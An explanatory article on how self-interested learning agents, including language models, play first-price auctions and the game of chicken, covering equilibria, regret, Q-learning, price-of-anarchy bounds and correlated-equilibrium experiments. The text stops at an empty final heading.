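# Self-interested learning agents in sealed-bid auctions and games of chicken

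## The two games and the agents that play them

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. The players in a game may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. Programs now play many real games. Bidding software competes for advertising space on web pages, and companies have begun to use language models to buy and negotiate for them. Many of these programs learn, meaning that the results of earlier choices affect later ones. Economists and computer scientists disagree about what happens when such programs meet and each pursues only its own earnings. Some expect the group to end up close to the best result it could have reached. Others expect collusion, such as bidders all keeping their bids low at the seller's expense. Still others expect conflict, because each agent holds out for the other to give way.

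Most of the disagreement shows up in two games that are simple enough to solve by hand. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. In chicken, two players head toward a collision, and each wants the other to swerve.

In both games, a player's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. A self-interested agent chooses the action that it expects will give it the highest payoff. It gives no weight to other players' payoffs, so it will not give up any of its own to help or hurt a rival. Social welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs. In an auction, that sum includes the seller's revenue. The price the winner pays goes to the seller, so it cancels out and welfare equals the item's value to the winner.

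A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The outcome need not be good for anyone, and the definition does not specify how players would reach it.

Both games are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Drivers in chicken disagree about who should swerve, but both want to avoid a crash. In *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) points out that auctions are not zero-sum, because an auction creates value by getting the object to the buyer who can make the best use of it. Rigorous analysis of auctions was therefore not possible until John Nash extended the theory of non-cooperative games beyond the zero-sum case in 1950.

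### Chicken

The game of chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves is the "chicken". Bertrand Russell compared the nuclear brinkmanship of the Cold War to it, and the comparison became common. In the table, the first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
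| **A goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by going straight if B swerves (7 against 6), and by swerving if B goes straight (2 against 0). The game therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria without randomness, and in each of them one driver goes straight while the other swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain a point by going straight. It nevertheless has the highest welfare in the table, 12 against 9 when only one driver swerves.

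There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Suppose B swerves with probability $q$. Then A can expect

$$\text{swerve: } 6q+2(1-q)=2+4q \qquad\qquad \text{straight: } 7q+0(1-q)=7q$$

The two are equal when $3q=2$, so $q=2/3$. At that rate A has no reason to prefer either action and can randomise too. If A also swerves two times in three, B has no reason to prefer either action. Both drivers then swerve in $4/9$ of meetings, exactly one swerves in another $4/9$, and they crash in the remaining $1/9$. Each averages $14/3$, or about 4.67, compared with the 6 each would get if both always swerved. A third party can raise that average by privately advising each driver, in what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium.

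In the mixed equilibrium, A's probability of swerving depends on B's payoffs rather than A's own, because it must leave B indifferent between swerving and going straight. If A swerved three times in four instead of two in three, B would average 5.25 by going straight and 5 by swerving, so B would always go straight. A worse crash also makes the equilibrium better for both drivers. With a crash payoff of −100 instead of 0, each would go straight only once in 103 meetings and would average about 5.96.

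The mixed equilibrium can give the drivers a higher or lower total than the pure ones, depending on the payoffs. Here their total is 9.33 when they randomise, slightly more than the 9 they share when one reliably yields, because they often both swerve. If each got 5 instead of 6 when both swerved, each would swerve only half the time and their total from randomising would fall to 7.

Biologists call the same game hawk-dove. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a version of it in 1973 to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. Two animals contest a resource worth $V$, and each can fight (hawk) or only make a display (dove). A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, and two doves share it. When two hawks fight, each is equally likely to gain $V$ or lose $C$, so each can expect $(V-C)/2$. If $C > V$, the payoffs fall in the same order as in the table above,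 and in the mixed equilibrium each animal plays hawk with probability $V/C$. If $V > C$, fighting is better whatever the other animal does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

In the biological version, the outcome depends on whether the animals can tell their roles apart, which the story of the two drivers obscures. In a single population whose members cannot tell which role they have, evolution in the standard model leads to the mixed equilibrium, with its steady rate of fights. With two distinguishable populations, the mixed equilibrium is unstable, and one population ends up always aggressive while the other always gives way. The roles can differ in a way that has nothing to do with strength. If every animal can tell the owner of a territory from the intruder, "the owner fights, the intruder leaves" is stable. The reverse rule is also stable, and in at least one species of spider the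 owner leaves.

### The first-price auction

Each bidder has a value for the item, which is the most it would be worth paying, and only that bidder knows it. A bidder with value $v$ who wins with a bid of $b$ earns $v-b$, and a loser earns nothing. Bidding the full value therefore guarantees a payoff of zero. Bidding less, which economists call shading, earns a profit if the bid wins but makes winning less likely.

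Software agents face the same trade-off as people. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), language-model agents bid in first-price auctions for the right to carry out the next step of a task. Each agent values that right at the revenue it expects later minus its own computing costs, and it bids that value multiplied by a shading factor below one.

How much to shade depends on what the others do. Take $n$ bidders whose values come independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so that every value in that range is equally likely. Suppose that all the rivals bid the fraction $(n-1)/n$ of their values. A bid of $b$ beats any one rival whose value is below $\frac{n}{n-1}b$, and with uniform values the chance of that is $\frac{n}{n-1}b$ itself. To win, the bid has to beat all $n-1$ rivals, so the expected payoff is

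$$\left(\frac{n}{n-1}\,b\right)^{n-1}(v-b)$$

This is zero at $b=0$ and at $b=v$, and positive in between. Setting its derivative to zero gives $(n-1)(v-b)=b$, and so

$$b=\frac{n-1}{n}\,v$$

Bidding this fraction is the best reply to rivals who do the same, so it is an equilibrium. The textbook chapter *Auctions* proves it this way. Bidders shade their bids less when they face more rivals. They offer half their value with two bidders, 80 per cent with five and 90 per cent with ten.

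In a two-bidder auction, a bidder with value 0.8 whose rival bids half its own value should bid 0.4. This bid wins with probability 0.8 and leaves a profit of 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.32. A bid of 0.3 would leave a profit of 0.5 but win with probability 0.6, and a bid of 0.5 would win for certain but leave a profit of 0.3, so either would have an expected payoff of 0.30.

In *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2017) reach the same answer without first guessing the fraction. They suppose that a bidder with value $v$ bids as though its value were $z$, for a payoff of $(v-s(z))\,z$, where $s$ is the unknown bidding rule. In equilibrium this payoff must be highest at $z=v$, which implies $s(v)=v/2$. They add that the equilibrium is unique whenever the values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

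The larger of two uniform values averages $2/3$. The winner pays half its value, so the seller expects $1/3$. Each bidder expects $1/6$, counting the auctions it loses. These three shares add up to $2/3$, the full average value of the item to the bidder who values it most. If both bidders offered only a tenth of their values, the bidder with the higher value would still win and welfare would not change, but the seller would collect only $1/15$ on average. Both bidders would therefore benefit from bidding low together, although each has a private interest in outbidding the other.

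### Second-price auctions and revenue equivalence

In a second-price auction the highest sealed bid again wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that this rule removes the need for shading. If the highest rival bid is $h$, a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price, which is $h$. Winning is profitable exactly when $h$ is below $v$. Compared with bidding $v$, bidding less can only make the bidder lose an auction it would have profited from, and bidding more can only make it win at a loss. Bidding one's true value is therefore at least as good as any other bid whatever the rivals do, which makes it a dominant strategy. A first-price auction has no such strategy, because the best bid depends on how the others bid.

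On average, the seller earns the same from a second-price auction as from a first-price auction, even though the second-price winner pays someone else's lower bid. With two uniform values, the second-price seller collects the smaller one, which averages $1/3$. With $n$ bidders, both formats raise $(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average.

The match is an instance of the revenue equivalence theorem. Vickrey proved special cases, and in 1981 Roger Myerson gave a general version, as did John Riley and William Samuelson in separate work. *A Survey of Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 2004) states the conditions. The bidders must be risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff, and their private information must come independently from one common distribution. Any two auction formats then bring in the same expected revenue if, in both, the item always goes to the bidder with the highest signal (here,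 the highest value) and a bidder with the lowest possible signal expects to gain nothing.

The proof in *Auctions* uses the rate at which a bidder's expected payoff grows with its value. In any equilibrium, this rate equals the bidder's chance of winning. When the bidder with the highest value always wins, that chance depends only on the values, not on the payment rule. The expected payoff therefore starts at zero and rises at the same rate in both formats, so the seller's expected revenue is also the same. With two bidders and uniformly distributed values, a bidder with value $v$ wins with probability $v$ and has an expected payoff of $v^2/2$, whether the winner pays its own bid of $v/2$ or a rival's bid that averages $v/2$.

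Real bidders often don't meet the conditions. As Klemperer explains, risk-averse bidders still bid their values in a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction they bid more than the formula gives, because they will give up some profit for a better chance of winning. The seller then earns more from the first-price format.

Shading does more harm when bidders are unequal, because the item can go to the bidder who values it less. Roughgarden and colleagues give Vickrey's own example, in which one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2. The weaker bidder faces stiffer competition, so it shades its bid less. By their equilibrium formulas, a weaker bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.67 and beats a stronger bidder with a value of 1.5, who bids about 0.57. A second-price auction would have given the item to the stronger bidder. Computer scientists measure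 the worst such loss with the price of anarchy, the welfare in the worst equilibrium as a fraction of the best achievable welfare.

### What an equilibrium settles

The two games pose different problems even to perfectly rational players. The symmetric first-price auction has one equilibrium. A bidder who knows the number of rivals and the range of their values can work out the equilibrium bid alone, and if everyone does so, the bidder who values the item most wins it. The difficulty is in calculating that bid or finding it by trial and error.

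The equilibria of chicken are easy to calculate, but they don't tell A whether to swerve. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. A prefers the one where B swerves, and B prefers the reverse. Because the game is otherwise symmetric, any argument A has for its preferred equilibrium is also available to B, and if both act on it, they crash. The only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy is the mixed one, where they crash in one of every nine meetings on average. Since the game doesn't settle who swerves, a driver can benefit from commitment, a visible and irreversible choice such as disabling the steering wheel before the start.

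Equilibrium analysis also assumes that players have worked out their equilibrium strategies before they play. Roughgarden and colleagues call that a strong assumption for repeated auctions with small stakes, such as those for internet advertising, where bidders probably experiment and adjust instead. Their eventual behavior depends on the rule they use to adjust.

### Learning by regret

One family of rules starts from a measure of hindsight. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its single best fixed action throughout. If $a_i^t$ is agent $i$'s action in round $t$, $a_{-i}^t$ the actions of everyone else and $u_i$ the agent's payoff, then regret after $T$ rounds is

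$$R_T=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(a,\,a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a_i^t,\,a_{-i}^t)\Big]$$

A driver who swerves in ten consecutive rounds of chicken, against an opponent who swerves in seven of them, earns $7\times 6+3\times 2=48$. Going straight every time would have earned $7\times 7=49$, so the driver's regret is 1, or 0.1 per round. If the opponent had swerved in only six rounds, swerving would have earned 44 and going straight 42, so the driver would have had no regret.

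A no-regret learner is a learning rule whose average regret per round, $R_T/T$, tends to zero (or below) whatever the other agents do. Simple rules such as multiplicative weights achieve this. Multiplicative weights keeps a weight for every action. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with what that action would have earned, then picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. Other versions need to observe only the payoff of the action the agent took, which is often all that a losing bidder sees.

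The guarantee holds against any opponents, including ones that set out to defeat the learner, but the comparison holds their moves fixed and leaves out how they would have reacted to different play. In chicken, many patterns of play satisfy the guarantee. If A always goes straight and B always swerves, neither has any regret, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Taking turns also leaves no regret, because each driver averages 4.5, while against the same moves always swerving would have averaged 4 and always going straight 3.5. If both drivers always swerve, however, each builds up a regret of 1 per round, so two no-regret learners cannot stay at this outcome, even though it has the highest welfare.

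### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, has no hindsight comparison. The agent keeps a running estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After taking the action, receiving a payoff $r$ and arriving in a new situation $s'$, it updates that one estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

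The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far a new experience shifts the old estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future payoffs count, and with $\gamma=0$ the agent considers only the current round. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random in case it is better. The situation $s$ can include what everyone did in the previous round, which lets the agent learn to respond to a rival's last bid. A rule that only averages over past rounds cannot do this.

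A small example shows how Q-learning differs from no-regret learning. Suppose two identical Q-learners play chicken with $\alpha=0.1$, $\gamma=0$, a single situation and no random trials, and both start with an estimate of 5 for going straight and 4 for swerving. They both go straight and crash three times, which lowers the estimate for going straight to 4.5, then 4.05, then about 3.65, below the estimate for swerving. Both then swerve and earn 6, which raises the estimate for swerving, so they keep swerving indefinitely. Neither learns that going straight would now pay 7, because neither tries it. Each agent's regret therefore grows by 1 in every round, although both are better off than in any symmetric equilibrium of the game.

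Random trials would eventually disrupt this arrangement, so how the agents explore can matter as much as their goals. Watkins's rule also has a proof that the estimates become correct, provided the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks in the right way. But the proof assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, which isn't true when the opponent is also learning. In that case, there is no general guarantee of low regret or of reaching an equilibrium.

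### Language models as players

A language model plays differently, by responding to a written prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including chicken, a high-stakes version of chicken, and first-price and second-price auctions. Each prompt contained the rules and payoffs in words, a round-by-round history of both players' moves and earnings, and a request for the next move. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the auctions lasted fifteen.

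The model's parameters do not change during such a game. It learns about its opponent only by reading the history, and no update formula links a bad result to a different choice next time. It starts with what it absorbed in training, which may include the textbook solution to the game in the prompt. It can therefore play well in the first round, when a Q-learner is still choosing more or less at random, but it can also apply a familiar strategy to a game that the strategy does not suit.

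*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gives an example of a model applying a first-price strategy where it doesn't belong. GPT-4o, now an old model, stated an intention to shade its bids, or bid below its value, in 66 per cent of its plans for first-price auctions and 68 per cent of its plans for second-price auctions, where shading is a mistake. It bid between 82 and 88 per cent of its value under both rules and under a third-price rule. The newer model families in the study either derived the right bid or stated that they would bid their true value.

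Chicken gives a model less to work out, and the differences between models are correspondingly stark. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) in single rounds with no history. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, went straight in 96 per cent of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. Two copies of the 8B version choosing independently at that rate would crash in about 92 per cent of their meetings, compared with 11 per cent at the mixed equilibrium of the matrix above.

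None of these three models comes close to swerving two times in three, and there is direct evidence that language models have trouble producing such mixtures. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one of two options with a given probability, with no opponent and no prizes. When the models reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, they almost always took the likelier option. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. This suggests that a model told to swerve with probability 2/3 would nearly always swerve, and an opponent who knew that would go straight and collect 7. Showing the models their earlier choices did not fix the problem, because some began choosing each option a set number of times. With a target of one in three, Gemma 4 chose the rarer option exactly three times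 out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas random draws would have done so in about 12.

Foster also tested the models in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by differing, so that every equilibrium is mixed. He raised one player's prize for a particular match. In equilibrium that player's probabilities should stay at one half because, as in chicken, the opponent's payoffs set them. Yet at the highest prize the reasoning models in that role chose the action with the big prize in at least 95 per cent of replies, much as 96 per cent of human subjects had done in an earlier experiment. In the sample of written reasoning that Foster read, Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium mixture in every reply but then argued for one of the two actions.

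When both prizes were equal, most of Foster's models nearly always picked whichever option the prompt listed first. Because he varied the order, the overall shares came out near one half without any model randomising. Affonso reports that models come close to the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies, but he also varied the order, so an average near one half in his data could have the same cause.

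A random-number tool greatly improved how well the models followed stated probabilities, and all six then matched them closely. In the game itself the tool was optional, and several models ignored it as the prize rose. Gemma 4 used it in 98 per cent of decisions when the prizes were equal and in 7 per cent when they were not. An informed opponent could not earn measurably more than the equilibrium payoff against Haiku and Luna, which drew random numbers in most of their decisions, but could earn about 4 to 14 per cent more against the other four models.

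## The case that good rules make self-interest nearly harmless

Mechanism design is the study of how to write the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result. Algorithmic game theory, a branch of computer science, adds guarantees about how bad the result can get. Many researchers in these fields hold that agents need not be kind for a market to work well, because suitable rules limit how much welfare selfish play can waste. Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, argue that online auctions should work even when bidders know little about one another and learn by experience instead of computing an equilibrium.

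The argument takes a different form in each game. The designer of an auction can set the rules for who wins and who pays. In chicken, nobody can change the payoffs once the two drivers are heading for a collision, but a third party can still give them information.

### Bounding the loss in a first-price auction

The price of anarchy of an auction format is the smallest share of the best achievable welfare that any equilibrium achieves, across every number of bidders and every distribution of their values. Computing it directly would mean solving auctions between unequal bidders, most of which have no closed-form solution. Roughgarden and colleagues avoid this problem with a proof that relies only on the fact that no bidder in equilibrium can gain by switching to a different bid. They consider a switch to half the bidder's own value.

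Let $v_i$ be bidder $i$'s value and $p$ the highest bid, which is also the price. If the bidder switches to $v_i/2$ and wins, it earns $v_i/2$. If it loses, it earns nothing, but then the price must be at least $v_i/2$, so $v_i/2-p$ is zero or negative. In either case,

$$\text{payoff from bidding } \tfrac{v_i}{2}\;\ge\;\tfrac{v_i}{2}-p$$

In equilibrium the bidder already earns at least as much as it would after the switch. The bidder with the highest value, $v^*$, therefore has a payoff $u^*$ of at least $v^*/2-p$. Welfare $W$ is the sum of the bidders' payoffs and the price, and no other bidder expects to lose money, so

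$$W\;\ge\;u^*+p\;\ge\;\left(\tfrac{v^*}{2}-p\right)+p\;=\;\tfrac{v^*}{2}$$

Bidders don't know who has the highest value or what the price will be, so the full proof states each step as an average over values and bids. This works because any bidder can calculate half its own value without knowing anything about its rivals.

The proof depends on the price cancelling in the last line. When the price is high, welfare is also high, because the winner is willing to pay that price. If the price is low, the bidder with the highest value could have won cheaply, so in equilibrium that bidder must already be earning a good payoff.

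A better choice of switch raises the guarantee from one half to $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, where $e\approx2.718$. The weak point of the half-value bid is a price just above $v/2$, where it wins nothing. A random bid avoids having any such point. Suppose the bidder draws its bid $b$ from the range between 0 and $(1-1/e)v$ with density $1/(v-b)$, so that higher bids are more likely. The bid wins when it exceeds $p$, and it then earns $v-b$. For any price within the range, the average payoff is

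$$\int_{p}^{(1-1/e)v}(v-b)\cdot\frac{1}{v-b}\,db=\left(1-\frac1e\right)v-p$$

The profit from each bid cancels the density, so the payoff falls steadily as the price rises. For prices above the range, the bidder earns nothing and the right-hand side is negative. The rest of the proof is the same, with $1-1/e$ in place of one half.

The same proof covers bidders who never reach an equilibrium. It only requires that each bidder do at least as well as it would have done with a bid chosen without reference to the rivals' bids, and a no-regret learner meets that condition on average over many rounds. A learner with no regret towards any fixed bid has none towards a random mixture of fixed bids. If the values stay the same for $T$ rounds and bidder $i$ has regret $R_i$, then

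$$\text{average welfare}\;\ge\;\left(1-\frac1e\right)v^*-\frac1T\sum_i R_i$$

and the last term disappears as $T$ grows. Roughgarden and colleagues report extensions to bidders who see only their own payoffs and to values that change every round. The guarantee does not extend to Q-learners, whose regret can keep growing. It also concerns only total welfare, so it leaves open how the bidders and the seller divide it and whether learning bidders keep their bids low.

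Bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, but in one respect the auction offers weaker protection. Suppose one bidder values the item at 1 and bids 0, while another values it at 0.1 and bids 2. The second bidder wins and pays nothing. The first could win only by paying 2, so neither gains by changing its bid, and the auction loses 90 per cent of the possible welfare. Syrgkanis and Tardos therefore prove their guarantee for second-price auctions only under the assumption that nobody bids above their value. They add that truthfulness is much less appealing when several sellers run auctions at once, because auctions that are truthful individually may not be truthful in combination.

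### How much bidders lose in practice

A symmetric first-price auction is efficient because it always gives the item to the bidder who values it most. Jin and Lu (2022) give an asymmetric example in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*. Alice's value is always 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 1, so Alice should always win. In an equilibrium of this auction, Bob bids $1-1/(4v)$ when his value $v$ is above 1/4, and Alice bids at random between 1/2 and 3/4. Alice is indifferent among the bids in that range because a bid of $b$ wins with probability $1/(4(1-b))$ and earns $1-b$ if it wins, so her expected profit is always 1/4.

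When Bob's value is 3/4, he bids 2/3 and beats Alice about 55 per cent of the time. Across all his possible values, the formulas imply that he wins one auction in four. Welfare is still about 96 per cent of the maximum, because Bob tends to win when his value is close to Alice's.

Jin and Lu also found the exact worst-case equilibrium welfare for first-price auctions in which bidders' values are independent. Earlier work had placed it between 74.3 and 86.9 per cent of the best achievable welfare. They showed, step by step, which features the worst auction must have, and arrived at one bidder whose value is always 1 facing a very large crowd. Each member of the crowd almost never wins, but the highest value among them varies randomly between 0 and about 0.73. Welfare in this auction approaches $1-1/e^2$, or about 86.5 per cent, of the best achievable.

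The proof of the 63 per cent bound doesn't assume that bidders' values are independent, so the bound still holds when values are correlated, for example because all bidders respond to the same news. Roughgarden and colleagues point to an example that reaches this bound, so no better general guarantee is possible. In a companion paper, *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022), Jin and Lu show that both figures remain the same even if bidders always settle on the best equilibrium, because some auctions have no equilibrium that does better.

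The 86.5 per cent figure applies to bidders in equilibrium, not to learning algorithms. In the companion paper's tables, the guarantee for no-regret learning is exactly 63 per cent if bidders may bid above their values. If they never do, the worst case with independent values is between 63 and about 81 per cent.

A possible loss of more than a third may not seem nearly harmless. Defenders of the first-price auction reply that the bound allows for very unusual markets. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, studied markets in which AI models bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. A model's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. Suppose that at least two models always value the prompt at a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the average highest value. Competition between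 them then keeps the winning bid above that floor, and the usual 63 per cent guarantee applies to the welfare above it. The guarantee becomes

$$\left(1-\frac1e\right)+\frac{\alpha}{e}$$

With $\alpha=1/2$, this is about 82 per cent. The improvement is less secure if the competition sometimes fails. If the models reach 90 per cent of the average highest value only nine times in ten, two such models leave the guarantee at 63 per cent, four raise it to 74 per cent, and sixteen raise it to 84 per cent.

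Trivedi and colleagues then simulated a market with 110 models and more than 30,000 prompts. The auction achieved 99.2 per cent of the best possible welfare in a typical equilibrium and 98.8 per cent in one they selected for low welfare. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average on it would have achieved 89.4 per cent. Among four hand-picked groups of four models, the largest loss was 5.1 per cent, in a group with one strong general-purpose model and three weaker ones. Replacing one of the weaker models with a second strong one cut the loss to 0.8 per cent.

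These results support the view that shading does little harm to society when competition is close. Trivedi and colleagues used an algorithm to compute near-equilibrium bids from the models' scores on past tests, so the results don't show how AI models bid or whether real bidders would find such bids.

### Many auctions at once

Online bidders often take part in many auctions at once, and an item's value to them can depend on what else they win. Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that the 63 per cent guarantee also holds for any number of simultaneous first-price auctions, provided that the items are not complements. Two items are complements if winning one makes the other more valuable, as with a left shoe and a right shoe. For auctions held one after another, they proved a guarantee half as large, about 32 per cent, when each bidder cares only about the best item it wins.

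The guarantee fails when items are complements. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (Christodoulou, Kovács and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier example with $m$ items in which the best achievable welfare exceeds equilibrium welfare by a factor that grows like $\sqrt m$. A bidder who needs a full set risks winning and paying for only part of it, so it may bid low even when it values the set more than any other bidder does.

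Simultaneous auctions can also lose welfare even when no values are hidden. Roughgarden and colleagues describe two bidders and two items, where each bidder values either item at 1, wants only one, and can bid on only one. In one equilibrium, each bidder picks an item at random and then a random bid between 0 and 1/2. Half the time they pick the same item and the other goes unsold, so the average welfare is 1.5 out of a possible 2. With ten bidders and ten items, the same behaviour leaves about 35 per cent of the items unsold, and as the numbers grow, the share sold falls towards $1-1/e$. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that the 63 per cent bound is still exact for simultaneous auctions in which bidders know one another's values, but that in a single auction with known values, even randomised equilibria lose no welfare.

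The two bidders here have the same problem as the drivers in chicken. Each would willingly take either item if it knew the other bidder was taking the remaining one. Assigning the items by coin toss would eliminate the loss. Jin and Lu's companion paper has a similar general result for the single-item auction, where some scheme of correlated bidding can always achieve full efficiency without giving any bidder a reason to deviate.

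### Private advice in chicken

The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws one outcome of the game at random, using probabilities that both players know, and privately tells each player only its own move. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by obeying, given that the other obeys. The mediator can't punish anyone and doesn't change the payoffs.

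In the chicken matrix used here, each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose the mediator never recommends a crash. With probability $s$ it tells both drivers to swerve, and otherwise it tells one to go straight and the other to swerve, choosing each driver equally often to go straight. A driver told to go straight knows that the other has been told to swerve, and so gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying.

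A driver told to swerve can't be sure what the other will do. The chance that the other driver will also swerve is $2s/(1+s)$, so the two choices pay

$$\text{obey: }\frac{2+10s}{1+s}\qquad\qquad\text{go straight: }\frac{14s}{1+s}$$

Obeying is at least as good as disobeying when $s\le 1/2$, where $s$ is the chance that both drivers swerve. Each driver's average payoff is $4.5+1.5s$, so it rises with $s$.

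| Chance that both are told to swerve | Average payoff for each driver | Told to swerve: payoff from obeying | Told to swerve: payoff from going straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin toss over who yields) | 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/3 (the three non-crash outcomes equally likely) | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | 5.25 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| 1 (both always swerve) | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The third rule is the best available. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the same matrix in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and confirms by linear programming that no correlated equilibrium has a total above 10.5, or 5.25 per driver. Each driver averages only 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium. Under the third rule, the drivers reach the higher total without crashing, even though neither cares about the other.

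The table also shows that the higher a rule's average payoff, the less a driver gains by obeying an instruction to swerve. Under the rule with the highest average, it gains nothing, so a small suspicion that the other driver is more likely to swerve than the rule implies would be enough to make it go straight. The coin toss gives the strongest incentive to obey, because a driver told to swerve gets 2 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. On this matrix, its average payoff is slightly lower than the mixed equilibrium's, but nobody crashes.

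Some correlated equilibria are worse than having no mediator. Suppose the mediator tells both drivers to go straight, causing a crash, 20% of the time, and recommends each of the two outcomes in which one driver yields 40% of the time. A driver told to swerve still knows that the other will go straight, so swerving is the better choice. A driver told to go straight faces a one-in-three chance of a crash, and going straight then pays 4.67 on average, the same as swerving. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so both obey, and each averages only 3.6.

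This matters for learning agents because, as Garrido-Merchán sets out, the long-run pattern of play between no-regret learners approaches the set of correlated equilibria in any game with two players and two actions each. This happens even though nobody gives them advice, because their past play links their actions as a mediator would. In chicken, that guarantees a total of at least 7.2 out of a possible 12, or 60 per cent. It does not determine where between 3.6 and 5.25 the drivers' average will end up, or who will do most of the yielding.

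### Conventions

Two players don't need a mediator if both can see some difference between them. John Maynard Smith, the biologist behind the hawk-dove game, called such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry when it has no effect on the payoffs. When two cars meet on a narrow road, for example, the drivers may follow the rule that whoever arrived first goes ahead. Arriving first doesn't make a crash less harmful, but the rule works as well as a coin toss. The driver who arrived first expects the other to wait, and gets 7 by going or 6 by waiting. The other driver expects the first to go, and gets 2 by waiting or 0 by going.

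As with owners and intruders, the opposite rule would be just as stable, but both drivers need to follow the same rule and agree on how it applies. If each driver independently misjudges who arrived first one time in ten, both will go in 9 per cent of meetings, which is close to the 11 per cent crash rate of the mixed equilibrium.

The fairness of a convention also depends on the feature it relies on. If two drivers each arrive first about half the time, they each average about 4.5. If the rule favours owners over intruders, and the same animal is always the owner, it gets 7 every time while its rival gets 2. The total is 9 in both cases, so a welfare measure that adds up payoffs does not show the difference.

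### Whether people follow the advice

Laboratory experiments have tested how well private recommendations work on people. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had 192 people, mostly students, play chicken for money against changing opponents. Each person played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. Players earned 7 each if both swerved and 0 each if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player earned 3 and the other earned 9. The instructions gave the probabilities behind the recommendations and said that players did not have to follow the recommendations.

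Different groups received recommendations from different rules. One was a coin toss to decide who yields, and another gave equal weight to the three non-crash outcomes. A harmful rule recommended a crash one time in five. The last rule, 80 per cent of the time, told both players to swerve. This would have paid well if everyone had obeyed, but it is not an equilibrium, because a player told to swerve would do better by going straight. The bracketed figures in the table are the shares that would have matched the advice by chance if players had ignored it and played the mixed equilibrium.

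| Recommendations | Average payoff if all obey | Share followed | Rounds ending in a crash | Average payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.9% | 5.39 |
| Coin toss over who yields | 6.00 | 67% (50%) | 11.3% | 5.65 |
| Three non-crash outcomes equally likely | 6.33 | 73% (53%) | 14.0% | 5.44 |
| Crash recommended one time in five | 4.80 | 54% (48%) | 19.2% | 5.18 |
| Both usually told to swerve | 6.80 | 60% (58%) | 16.9% | 5.35 |

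People followed the first two rules far more often than chance would predict, and increasingly so as they gained experience. When following the advice was not an equilibrium, they largely ignored it, and by the last five rounds they followed it only 51 per cent of the time. The harmful rule also had little influence on them, although obeying it is an equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow advice only if it is both self-enforcing and better than what they could achieve without it.

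The benefits were nevertheless modest. Even the coin toss, which reduced crashes the most, prevented less than a third of them. The differences in earnings among the four rules were too small to distinguish from chance. Players who disobeyed also gave up money. Under the rule with three equally likely outcomes, average compliance rates imply that a player told to swerve could expect about 5.0 by obeying and 4.5 by going straight, while a player told to go straight could expect about 6.6 by obeying and 5.9 by swerving.

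An earlier experiment helps explain why people passed up these gains. Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, also tried to induce a profitable correlated equilibrium in a game of this type. Against other people, players followed about 80 per cent of the recommendations and were reluctant to accept some of them. Against robots that always obeyed, they followed the advice well enough to bring about the equilibrium. This was still true when another person received the robot's earnings, so the difference came from doubt about what the other player would do, not from generosity or envy towards the opponent.

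### Who supplies the signal

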